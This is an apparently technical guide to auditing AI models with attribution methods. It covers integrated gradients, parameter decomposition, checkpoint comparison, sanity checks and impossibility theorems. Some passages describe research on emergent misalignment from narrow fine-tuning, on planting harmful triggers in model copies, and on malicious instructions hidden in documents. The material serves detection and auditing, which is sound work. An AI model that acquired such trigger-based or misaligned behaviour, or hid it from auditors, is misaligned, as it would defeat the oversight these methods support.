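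The researchers compared their hand edit with LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, it disturbed both less. The researchers say they chose the task because the model seemed to have a few parts devoted to emoticons. A harmful behaviour may share its weights with useful ones, so this is evidence that such edits are possible, but not that they would work on a fault an auditor happens to find.

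### Why the graph is not the computation

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that explaining an attribution graph does not explain the network's computation. The graph shows how strong each influence is for one prompt but not the rule that produces it, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone.

In the example network at $a = b = 1$, a graph would show contributions of 3, −2 and 0.5 to the harm score. A network with no ReLUs, $y = 3a - 2a + 0.5b$, has the same contributions at that point, so its graph would be identical. But when the trigger is halved, the example network's output stays at 1.5 while the other network's falls to 1. An auditor therefore could not tell from either graph whether a weaker trigger would be safe.

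The connections in the published graphs also come from gradients. Each is the gradient of a later part's activation with respect to an earlier part's, multiplied by the earlier part's activation and causal importance. Saturation can therefore make a connection look weaker than it is, even though the decomposition no longer relies on gradients. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how parts interact inside the nonlinear functions, but call their evidence preliminary.

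### Comparing two checkpoints

Parameter decomposition needs only the finished model. To find out what introduced a behaviour, an auditor needs two checkpoints, one from before the behaviour appeared and one from after. Interpolation blends them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights. Each weight or group of weights can have its own $\alpha$, where 0 restores the old value and 1 keeps the new one.

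The difficulty is that changes in weights multiply one another. Take a model with two weights and the output $y = w_1 w_2$, and suppose fine-tuning moves both weights from 1 to 2. The output goes from 1 to 4, a rise of 3. There are several reasonable ways to divide that rise:

| Method | Credit to $w_1$ | Credit to $w_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply one change to the old model | 1 | 1 | 2 |
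| Restore one weight in the new model | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Integrate along the path between checkpoints | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

For the last row, both weights equal $1 + \alpha$ along the path. The gradient with respect to $w_1$ is $w_2$, so its score is

$$(2 - 1)\int_0^1 (1 + \alpha)\, d\alpha = 1.5,$$

and the same goes for $w_2$. These scores are complete, but no single restoration lowers the output by 1.5. A developer who plans to restore one weight should use the 2, and one who wants to divide the whole rise between the changes should use the 1.5.

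The straight path also doesn't describe what happened during training. If $w_1$ had changed first, it would have raised the output from 1 to 2, earning a credit of 1, and $w_2$ would then have raised it from 2 to 4, earning a credit of 2. The opposite order would reverse the credits. Checkpoints saved partway through training could show the order, which can't be determined from the two endpoints alone.

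### Narrow training and broad misalignment

Arora and colleagues applied Matryoshka attribution, which learns a ranking by trying subsets of many sizes, to weight changes between checkpoints. They scored each row of a weight matrix instead of each weight. One of their experiments, on emergent misalignment, tested whether a few of the changes account for what the model learned and whether the same changes spread the bad behaviour beyond the training subject.

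The researchers fine-tuned chat models on medical or financial questions with misaligned answers, then asked them about other subjects. They also built harmless versions of the problem that a simple program can grade. In one, they trained the model on French questions with German answers and tested whether it would also answer English questions in German. Others used pirate speech, British spelling, or text in all capitals or all lower case. Each fine-tuning run used 7,200 examples.

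Applying only the top-ranked 0.1% of the weight changes to the original model recovered nearly all of the improvement on held-out examples of the training task. It recovered less of the improvement on the training examples, which suggests that memorising them takes many more small changes. Less than 1% of the changes was enough to restore the trained behaviour on its own subject, but reproducing its spread to other subjects usually took more. In some cases, a very small subset restored the behaviour on its own subject with almost no spread.

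That result would be useful to a developer, but it didn't hold everywhere. With medical advice on Qwen 2.5 14B, narrow and broad misalignment appeared together as the researchers added more of the changes. The letter-case task on Gemma 2 9B gave a similar result.

Arora and colleagues trained the ranking to reproduce good performance on the fine-tuning data, so it favours changes that explain the narrow task. Changes that mainly cause broad misalignment could rank low for that reason alone. Even when the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment appear together, another ranking might separate them. An auditor interested in the broad misalignment would need to optimise the ranking for a measure of it.

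In separate work on refusals, Arora and colleagues found that about 1% of the weights sufficed to account for the behaviour.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor first needs both checkpoints, which often requires the developer's cooperation. Before scoring anything, the auditor should measure the behaviour in both. If the earlier model already behaves badly, the difference between the checkpoints can explain only how much worse the behaviour became. The emergent misalignment experiment also used the exact fine-tuning data, which a developer may be less willing to share than the weights.

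They also need a measure of the behaviour that works on many prompts. A single harmful reply can disappear after almost any change to the weights, since a slightly different first word may lead to a different answer. Language and letter case are easy to check automatically, but a person or another model usually has to judge whether replies are misaligned, and the judge's errors will affect the ranking.

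The last requirement is a check on unrelated abilities. A model that can no longer write a coherent sentence won't give harmful advice, so restoring weights can appear to remove the cause of the behaviour when it has only broken the model. The auditor should run the same tests of abilities such as mathematics and general knowledge before and after restoring the chosen weights, and should also restore a random set of the same size for comparison. If restoring the random set removes the behaviour just as well, the ranking has not identified the weights responsible.

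Even a small set of changes that passes these checks may be hard to interpret. In the example network, the set would be a single bias, with nothing to indicate that it controls a trigger. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest applying parameter decomposition to the weight difference, which might split what fine-tuning added into parts with recognisable functions. They list this as future work and report no experiment.

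## Test whether the scores match what the model does

An attribution method returns scores for any model and any prompt, even when the scores are unrelated to the reply. The auditor therefore needs to test the method on the model under audit, using the same settings that produced the scores. The tests below are for scores over inputs. MIB offers a comparable check for internal components.

### Randomise the weights

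The most basic check is whether the scores depend on what the model learned. The auditor copies the model, replaces its trained weights with random numbers and scores the same prompt again. If the new scores resemble the old ones, the scores reflect the prompt or the network's architecture, so they can't explain anything the model learned in training.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced this test for image classifiers. Their largest network was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs. They randomised it in 17 stages, from the output layer down, and compared the heatmap at each stage with the original:

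| Method | After randomising the weights |
|---|---|
| Gradient | changed |
| GradCAM, which scores regions from gradients at the last convolutional layer | changed |
| Guided backpropagation, a gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU on the way back | no change |
| Guided GradCAM, the product of the previous two | no change |
| Integrated gradients and gradient times input | looked similar, but the signs changed |

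"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained new networks to over 95% accuracy on shuffled training labels, which the networks could achieve only by memorising. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture. Its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. A heatmap can therefore trace the outline of a bird convincingly even if the network cannot recognise birds.

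The result for integrated gradients depends on how one measures similarity. An earlier workshop version of the work reported that integrated gradients barely changed. Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, replied in *A Note About* (2018). The comparison had ignored the signs of the scores and used images of handwritten digits in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero, whatever the network, and two lists that share so many zeros automatically have a high rank correlation.

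When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. Most of the remaining correlation came from the method's last step, which multiplies by the pixel's brightness. Even two lists of random numbers correlate at 0.42 when multiplied by the same image. When Sundararajan and Taly kept the scores' signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included. Adebayo and colleagues also report in their full paper that the signed correlation drops to zero almost as soon as the top layers are random.

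In the example network, reversing the signs of the three output weights changes the harm score from 1.5 to −1.5 and the integrated gradients scores from 1 and 0.5 to −1 and −0.5. If the signs are ignored, the two explanations are identical, although the first describes a trigger that causes harm and the second describes one that prevents it.

For a prompt, the auditor should keep the scores' signs and leave out any tokens that can't receive credit, since their zeros would inflate the correlation as the black pixels did. The type of correlation also matters. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which used the test, found more similarity with Pearson correlation than with rank correlation. Some papers, including *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network* (2022), also criticise randomising from the top layer down.

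Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, question whether failing the test shows that a method is faulty. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a random network and a trained one may both respond mainly to the digit. Their heatmaps would then match even if the method were working correctly. Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the correct heatmap for a trained network differs from the one for a random network. In one task, the network had to tell whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. Guided backpropagation gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks on these tasks, so it passed, as did the plain gradient.

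They conclude that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. I agree, but a failure on the audited prompt is still a reason to discard the scores, whatever caused it, because scores that would look the same for an untrained model are no evidence of what this model learned. Passing is much weaker evidence that the scores are right, since the plain gradient passes and still gives the saturated trigger in the example network a score of zero.

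### Delete and insert features in order

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and re-scores the original reply after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls early. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order, so the output should rise early. The average height of each curve gives a single number. In the example network:

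| Order | Output during deletion | Average | Output during insertion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger first | 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.67 | 0, 1, 1.5 | 0.83 |
| Topic word first | 1.5, 1, 0 | 0.83 | 0, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.67 |

Ranking the trigger first gives the lower deletion average and the higher insertion average, so that ranking is better on both tests. An input with hundreds of tokens has too many possible orders to try, so the auditor compares the method's ranking with several random ones. The method fails if its curve is no better than the random rankings' curves.

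The two tests can give different results. Nguyen's integrated gradients rankings beat random orders for 91% of the generated tokens under deletion but only 78% under insertion. One reason to run both tests is that causes can be redundant. If either of two phrases is enough to produce an effect, deleting one changes nothing, but inserting it into an empty prompt produces the whole effect. In both tests, the auditor should change only the features that were eligible for credit and measure the quantity that the scores explain.

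Both tests also run the model on damaged prompts, as removal methods do. The effect of such inputs is easiest to identify where real inputs obey known rules. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) studied classifiers that sort network traffic into benign and malicious. For example, the maximum packet length in a connection can't be less than the average packet length, but a deletion test that replaces one of these values with its average over the whole dataset can easily create a record that breaks this rule.

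They prove that if a method and its test consult a model only on inputs that obey the rules, two models that give the same information on those inputs must receive the same scores and the same test result. Once the test uses impossible inputs, that guarantee disappears. Suppose $v = 0$ in every real input. The models

$$f(u, v) = 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g(u, v) = v$$

then always give the same output in practice, but the gradient with respect to $v$ is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. A test that sets $v$ to 1 would report that $v$ matters in one model and not in the other.

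Language has no such list of rules. An auditor can reduce the problem by replacing a suspect phrase, rather than deleting it, and checking that the conclusion holds across several innocuous replacements that fit the sentence.

### Why retraining answers a different question

Hooker and colleagues published ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in 2019 to address the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The tester removes the highest-scoring features from every training example, trains a new model on what is left, and measures how far accuracy falls. Because the new model has trained on inputs with gaps, a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information than the unfamiliarity of the gaps.

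The drawback of retraining is that the test no longer measures the audited model. Suppose the trigger and the topic word always appear together in the training data. The example network gets 1 of its 1.5 from the trigger. If someone removes the trigger from the data and retrains, the new network can learn to produce the full 1.5 from the topic word alone. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the trigger looks unimportant, although the original network depended on it.

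ROAR therefore measures how much information the removed features add about the right answer, beyond what the remaining features provide. This is useful for comparing attribution methods across a dataset, but it can't establish what caused a particular harmful reply. Retraining a large chatbot for each method and each share of deleted tokens would also be extremely expensive.

In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, one attribution method did well at selecting features for retraining but less well at predicting the original model's behaviour. They used attribution rankings to discard input features and then retrained four kinds of classifier. With a version of integrated gradients adapted to the traffic rules, they discarded 90.5% of the input features and lost only 0.89 percentage points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy. This was one of the two best trade-offs among the 16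 configurations they compared. However, the same method came third of four adapted methods at predicting how replacing features would affect the original neural network.

### Check numerical error and completeness

Some scores are wrong because of a bug or too little computation. For a linear model, the exact integrated gradients score for each input is its weight multiplied by its change from the baseline. Nguyen ran his code on such a model and matched the exact scores to within one part in 100,000, so a bug in his code didn't cause the large completeness gap on OLMoE.

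After a check like this, the auditor measures the gap on the audited model and repeats the calculation with more points along the path, which should shrink the gap. On an instruction-tuned diffusion language model, the gap fell from 128% of the change in output with one point to 13% with 2,048 points, although it rose slightly twice as points were added. If the gap stays large, as it did on OLMoE, the test has failed.

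Percentage errors can mislead when the output is close to its baseline value, because a tiny error is then a huge percentage of the change. Nguyen avoids this by summing the errors and the changes in output over all the generated tokens, then dividing the total error by the total change.

A small gap doesn't make the scores faithful. In the example network, completeness only requires the two scores to sum to 1.5:

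| Trigger | Topic word | Complete? | Predicts both deletions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1.5 | yes | no |
| −10 | 11.5 | yes | no |

A 500-token prompt has 500 scores, and completeness fixes only their total. Real methods satisfy other conditions too, but these don't guarantee that the individual scores match what the model does. Nguyen cites a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that complete, linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at some tasks, such as identifying a feature the model uses by mistake.

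Incomplete scores can still give useful rankings, as Nguyen's did on OLMoE. The size of the gap correlated too weakly with the ranking's advantage over random for an auditor to judge a ranking by its gap (−0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion).

### Change the input slightly

A stability test makes small changes to the input and compares the scores. If swapping one harmless word for a synonym reverses their ranking, an auditor can't say much about prompts of that kind. It is hard to decide how much change in the scores is too much, because sometimes they ought to change.

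When the trigger in the example network rises from 0.3 to 0.35, with $b = 1$, the harm score rises from 1.4 to 1.5. The gradient for the trigger drops from 3 to 0, while its integrated gradients score moves from 0.9 to 1. The gradient is unstable here but accurate, since the slope does fall to zero when the trigger reaches one third. Garson's algorithm gives scores of two thirds and one third for every input, so it is perfectly stable, but it doesn't explain the network's output for any of them.

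In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual stability tests confuse a weakness of the model with a weakness of the attribution method. These tests often add a little noise to an image and treat the result as equivalent to the original. But if the model now classifies the image as a different object, a faithful explanation should change. When the researchers added noise of up to 0.05 to each pixel value, the classifier misclassified about half of the noisy copies. With noise of up to 0.06, it misclassified 85%.

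They therefore count two inputs as similar only if the inputs are close and the model's logit for the original class is also close:

$$|F_y(x) - F_y(\tilde{x})| \le \delta, \qquad \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert_2 \le \rho.$$

Here $F_y$ is that logit, $\tilde{x}$ is the altered image, and $\delta$ and $\rho$ are limits that the tester chooses. Kiourti and colleagues train a small generative network for each original to produce these images, which takes between 46 seconds and three minutes. They then average the distance between the original's scores and those of the generated images. On this measure, the attribution methods ranked in the same order on a well-trained classifier as on a badly trained one. The order changed when they used an older measure.

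The principle is sound, but the limits are loose. The examples allow the logit to change by up to 5, which can shift the odds between two classes by a factor of about 150. The measure also depends on the size of the scores, so a method that gives small scores will look stable unless the auditor rescales them first.

An auditor can apply the principle to text without needing a generative network. The auditor paraphrases the prompt, re-scores the original reply under each paraphrase, and compares attributions only for paraphrases that leave the reply about as likely as before. It is unclear how much change is acceptable, because Kiourti and colleagues tested only classifiers of digits, small photographs and chest X-rays.

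A stable method can also be unfaithful. SmoothGrad was the second most stable method in the paper's comparison and the least faithful. The paper raises the possibility of a trade-off between stability and faithfulness, which seems plausible for SmoothGrad because averaging over noisy copies of an input also blurs real differences between inputs.

### Plant a known cause

In most audits, nobody knows the true cause of a harmful reply. To test a method on a known cause, the auditor can train a copy of the model to reply harmfully to a chosen phrase, then check whether the method ranks that phrase first. If it doesn't, the auditor can't trust the method to rule out other causes of the same kind.

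Yona and Greenfeld tested this on images. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to pictures of handwritten digits, then trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy, so each must have relied on the relevant object. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the shape for the second. In a harder version, the researchers placed two photographs side by side and fine-tuned a network to classify only one of them. Both methods highlighted the correct photograph in the published examples, but the network reached only 77% accuracy, and Yona and Greenfeld judged the heatmaps by eye.

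Planting the cause in the input is easier, as Wang and colleagues did by hiding malicious instructions in long documents. This leaves the audited model unchanged, but it tests only causes that the model already responds to. In a related test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues used an attack to alter features of a traffic record, then checked whether the highest-scoring features were among the altered ones. LIME's top feature was an altered one 6.4% of the time, and 15.2% of the time after they adapted LIME to the traffic rules. Standard SHAP's top feature was never an altered one. I wouldn't count this heavily against SHAP, since an attack can alter features that the classifier hardly uses.

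Success with a planted cause transfers only to causes that work in a similar way. Suppose the auditor adds a new phrase $c$ to a copy of the example network:

$$y_{\text{copy}} = y + 2c.$$

At $a = b = c = 1$, the gradient gives the planted phrase a score of 2, the highest of the three, so it passes. It still gives the original trigger a score of zero, because the trigger's effect has levelled off and the planted phrase's hasn't. If the planted phrase's effect had also levelled off, as $\min(3c, 1)$ does, the gradient would have failed.

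The auditor should plant several kinds of cause, including one that saturates, two that are each sufficient, two that work only together, and one with a weak effect. Even then, fine-tuning a copy on a single phrase may produce a simpler mechanism than months of ordinary training would. A planted cause is also much easier to find than one nobody has described, because the auditor knows what to look for.

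### Require a pass on each test

A good result on one test can't make up for a bad result on another. El-Mahmoud and colleagues keep separate records for this reason instead of combining them into one grade. The table gives their results for the neural network, averaged over four datasets of network traffic. "Adapted" methods use inputs or baselines chosen to respect the traffic rules:

| Method | Faithfulness | Repeatability | Similarity under attack |
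|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| LIME | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Adapted SHAP | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Adapted integrated gradients | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Adapted DeepLIFT | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| Adapted LIME | −0.07 | 0.46 | 0.13 |

Faithfulness is the correlation between the size of the scores and how far the model's output falls when average values replace the top features. Repeatability is the overlap between the top features when the same method runs again on the same input. The last column compares the scores before and after an attack on the input and averages the result over five attack strengths. A value of 1 means the two sets of scores point in the same direction.

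DeepLIFT gives identical scores every time and is moderately faithful, but after an attack its scores are almost unrelated to the originals. SHAP is the most faithful method, and adapted DeepLIFT is the most stable. Six of the methods have a repeatability of 1.00, which shows only that their calculations involve no random choices.

LIME uses random samples, but its repeatability was still perfect on two of the datasets for all three types of classifier. Its faithfulness in those six cases ranged from 0.19 to 0.66. When the researchers changed how LIME sampled its inputs, its average repeatability in those cases fell to 0.575, so the perfect scores depended on the sampling procedure.

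Agreement between methods is not a safe guide to faithfulness either. The rankings from adapted integrated gradients and adapted DeepLIFT correlated above 0.91 on three of the four datasets, and at 0.97 on one of those, yet the methods' average faithfulness was only 0.43 and 0.54. Both methods explain the same network and choose their baseline by the same rule, which probably accounts for much of the agreement.

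The attack column needs the correction that Kiourti and colleagues recommend. At medium strength, the attack changed the classifier's decision in 51.5% of the cases it had got right, even after the researchers repaired the altered records to obey the traffic rules. Some of the change in the scores may therefore be accurate. The faithfulness column also has a problem because replacing features with averages can break the same rules, and the study doesn't measure how often this happened. The study also gives no margins of error, so a difference such as 0.51 against 0.54 may be due to chance.

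None of these studies gives a pass mark for relying on a result, so the auditor should choose pass marks before running the tests and base them on the intended claim. To claim that a phrase caused one reply, the auditor needs a deletion or replacement test on that phrase. Claiming that the phrase accounted for 40% of the harm score also requires a small completeness gap, and extending the claim to similar prompts requires stability across paraphrases.

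## Look for a fault nobody has named in advance

An auditor who suspects a particular feature can delete it, plant it in a copy of the model, or compare prompts with and without it. Without a suspect, the auditor has to look through the attribution scores and notice that something is wrong. A score measures how much a feature contributed, not whether it should have. In the example network at $a = b = 1$, the trigger scores 1 and the topic word 0.5, but the auditor needs knowledge of the task to recognise that the trigger is illegitimate.

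False alarms also do more damage in a search. Suppose an auditor screens 1,000 features, one of which is a real fault, with a method that flags 90% of real faults and 5% of harmless features. It will flag about 50 harmless features, so each flagged feature has less than a 2% chance of being the fault. An auditor who runs out of time while investigating the harmless ones will miss the fault even if the method flagged it.

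The fault may also not appear in the prompts the auditor looks at. At $a = 0$ and $b = 1$, integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 0 to the trigger and 0.5 to the topic word. A clean network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5b)$, gets the same scores.

### Signals planted in images

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal a fault the user doesn't know about. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and name dog breeds. In each case they added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

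To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images the model had assigned to other classes. They called the model faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the signal's class, and clean if, for every signal, fewer than 10% did.

They then compared heatmaps from four methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. Their measure of visual similarity is 1 for identical pictures. By their rule of thumb, 0.2–0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. The ideal heatmap in this table highlights the signal and nothing else, and the ranges cover the four methods on the bone-age task:

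| Heatmaps compared | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on images with the signal, against the ideal | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Faulty model against clean model, images without the signal | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| Faulty model against clean model, images with the signal | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Clean model on images with the signal, against the ideal | 0.46–0.61 | – |

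The first row shows that the methods could point to a tag but not to a blur, even when the image contained one. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model responded to, but not which property of that part mattered. If it highlights a blurred background, the user can't tell whether the model responded to the trees or to the blur. Prompts probably have the same problem, since a model might respond to a request's formal tone or length, which can't be found in any single token.

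The last row concerns false alarms. These models ignored the tag, yet their heatmaps still moderately resembled one that highlights only the tag. The results for dog breeds were worse. The gradient's heatmaps matched the tag-only heatmap slightly better for clean models (0.76) than for faulty ones (0.71), and integrated gradients scored 0.77 for clean models and 0.79 for faulty ones. A user who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it.

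The second row, which represents an auditor who sees only ordinary images, is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods give no warning in this case. But for three of the four methods, the heatmaps were only weakly similar to those from a clean model. There is no comparison between two clean models, whose heatmaps might differ just as much.

The absolute values also deserve some caution, because an appendix table in the same paper lists figures of 0.49 to 0.92 for the blur, under unexplained labels. The general finding has other support, though. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues had already found in 2021 that attribution methods were ineffective for signals that aren't visible.

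Two other kinds of explanation had similar limits:

- **Concept activation** measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them by name, but had trouble with the blur. Scores for the ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, gave no hint that anything was wrong. It raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps.
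- **Training-point ranking** lists the training images that most influenced a prediction. For a faulty model and an image with a tag, more of the top-ranked images also had tags. But this helps only if the user chooses an image with a tag and knows what to look for. Because those images all belonged to the correct class, a standard quality measure rated the faulty model's explanations as better.

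### What people made of the explanations

The similarity scores don't show what a person would conclude, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Each rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median ratings:

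| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

No group rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the group that saw concept scores rejected it with one. The heatmaps had some use, since unwarned participants who saw them rated the faulty model a point lower than the clean one, while those who saw no explanation rated the two equally. But the heatmap group's median rating for the faulty model was 3, the middle of the scale, and the warning didn't lower it. An auditor in that position would have a vague doubt but no specific fault to investigate.

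All of this comes from image classifiers. For text, Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar 2021 study by Bastings and colleagues, which found that a method's success depended on the task, the signal and the dataset.

### Information that people can't see

A fault could leave traces in an explanation that people fail to notice. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, looked for such traces with a trained classifier instead of a person. For each planted signal (a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 faulty models and 100 clean ones to recognise shapes. They used explanations from 70 of each to teach the classifier to tell faulty from clean, then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

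With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on dSprites, a set of simple shape images, and 99–100% on another set, 3dshapes. On images that had no planted signal and came from classes the signal never accompanied, it was still right 59–69% of the time on dSprites and 98–100% on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues note that these heatmaps show nothing obvious that a person could use.

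They contrast the result with the earlier study, but the two tasks are very different. Participants in the earlier study saw explanations of a model but no labelled examples of what a faulty one looks like. The classifier learned from labelled explanations of 140 models, half of which had the fault it would later have to detect. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An auditor who already had 70 copies of a model known to share a fault, and 70 known to lack it, would have little left to search for.

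It is also unclear what the classifier picked up. Training on altered images may change a network in many small ways, and a classifier can use any of them. Near-perfect accuracy on unaffected images shows that the two groups of models produce different heatmaps, but it doesn't show that the heatmaps locate the fault. The auditor would learn that something is wrong but would still need to identify the fault.

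Cardozo and colleagues make a stronger case against the similarity measure. They built heatmaps out of noise, which can't contain any information about the model. Their classifier scored 51% on these, as it should. But the same heatmaps scored 0.965 for similarity to the ideal heatmap, where a perfect explanation scored 1. In contrast, Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity of less than 0.00023 for two random images. The measure evidently depends heavily on how researchers prepare the images, so comparing scores within one study is safer than using a fixed threshold.

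### Same score, opposite behaviour

Better eyesight would not solve every problem, because two models can behave differently and still receive identical scores. Consider two functions of a single input that both go from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(4x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(6x - 3).$$

The second function, $g$, has the same form as the trigger's part of the example network. It rises to 2 at $x = 0.5$ and then falls to 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives both $f$ and $g$ a score of 1. For $g$, the slope is 4 over the first half of the path and −2 over the second, so the score is $4 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 0.5 = 1$.

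Suppose $x$ is the strength of a phrase and the output is a harm score. Weakening the phrase from 1 to 0.9 lowers the score from 1 to 0.9 under $f$ but raises it from 1 to 1.2 under $g$. An auditor who sees only the score of 1 can't tell whether weakening the phrase will lower or raise it.

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues turned this kind of example into a general theorem about every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness has its usual meaning, except that when the baseline is a set of inputs, the average output over that set replaces the output at the baseline. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would have if its function were the whole model.

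Together, the two properties leave no freedom for such a model. If $f_j$ is the function for feature $j$, its score must be

$$s_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_j(X_j)\big],$$

where $X_j$ is drawn from the baseline. The formula contains the value at the input and the average value over the baseline, but nothing about the slope at the input. One can therefore fix any behaviour near the input and then bend the function further away until the score comes out at any chosen number.

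The theorem needs two assumptions to make room for this bending:

1. The feature can vary over an interval around its actual value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in which the auditor wants to predict the model's behaviour.
2. The set of possible models is rich enough to include functions with the chosen behaviour near the input and simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

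Suppose an auditor uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls as $x$ increases. Let $p$ be the probability that the auditor answers "rises" after seeing a score of 1. The auditor is right about $f$ with probability $p$ and right about $g$ with probability $1 - p$. These probabilities add up to 1, the same total a coin toss would give. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the same limit holds for any pair of local behaviours and any rule that uses only the scores.

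A score of zero doesn't show that a feature is harmless either. Suppose $x$ is the strength of a phrase in the input, and the model's harmful output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(4x - 2)$. This function is 0 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, so the phrase's score at $x = 1$, measured from a baseline of $x = 0$, is zero. At $x = 0.5$ the function's value is 1. An auditor searching for high scores would miss the phrase, although a weaker version of it is harmful.

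### How far the theorem reaches

The worst-case guarantee shows that some models defeat any rule based on these scores, but it doesn't show that a typical trained model does. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also looked at averages. For very simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn at random, they prove that under certain baselines the score differs in sign from the slope between 25% and 50% of the time.

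They then tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and checked how well each method could predict whether raising the feature raises the output, and whether the output is unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image result is not very surprising, because each feature was a single pixel, and a slight change in one pixel's brightness rarely matters.

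The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change to the input, a test based on the gradient can always tell a sensitive feature from an insensitive one. But the gradient is still the wrong method for finding out what would happen if a saturated trigger were removed.

The theorem only partly covers what happens when a feature is removed. For both $f$ and $g$, a score of 1 correctly predicts that setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 1, because the auditor is asking about the baseline itself. With several features, interactions can make such predictions wrong, but that is a separate problem. The proof also assumes inputs that vary continuously. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few possible values, which fits a word with many possible replacements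 better than a phrase that is either present or absent.

### Ask the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that the auditor decide exactly what they want to know, then run the model until the answer is clear. One extra run at $x = 0.9$ is enough to tell $f$ from $g$.

They also calculate how many runs a more general test needs. Suppose the auditor wants to know whether moving a feature anywhere within a range $\delta$ changes the output by at least $\varepsilon$, and the output can't change faster than $L$ units per unit of input. An effect that large can't be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range of values, so random sampling will eventually find it. With $n$ runs at random values, the test never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability

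$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, the fraction is 0.4, and five runs detect the effect 92% of the time. If ten features can vary together, the same test needs roughly 20,000 runs to exceed a 90% detection rate. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, so nobody could apply the test to every combination of words in a long prompt. The auditor also needs a value for $L$, and a large $L$ makes the test much slower.

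This is a sound way to check for a suspected fault, but it isn't a way to find faults nobody has thought of, because someone must first name the ten features and decide how large a change counts.

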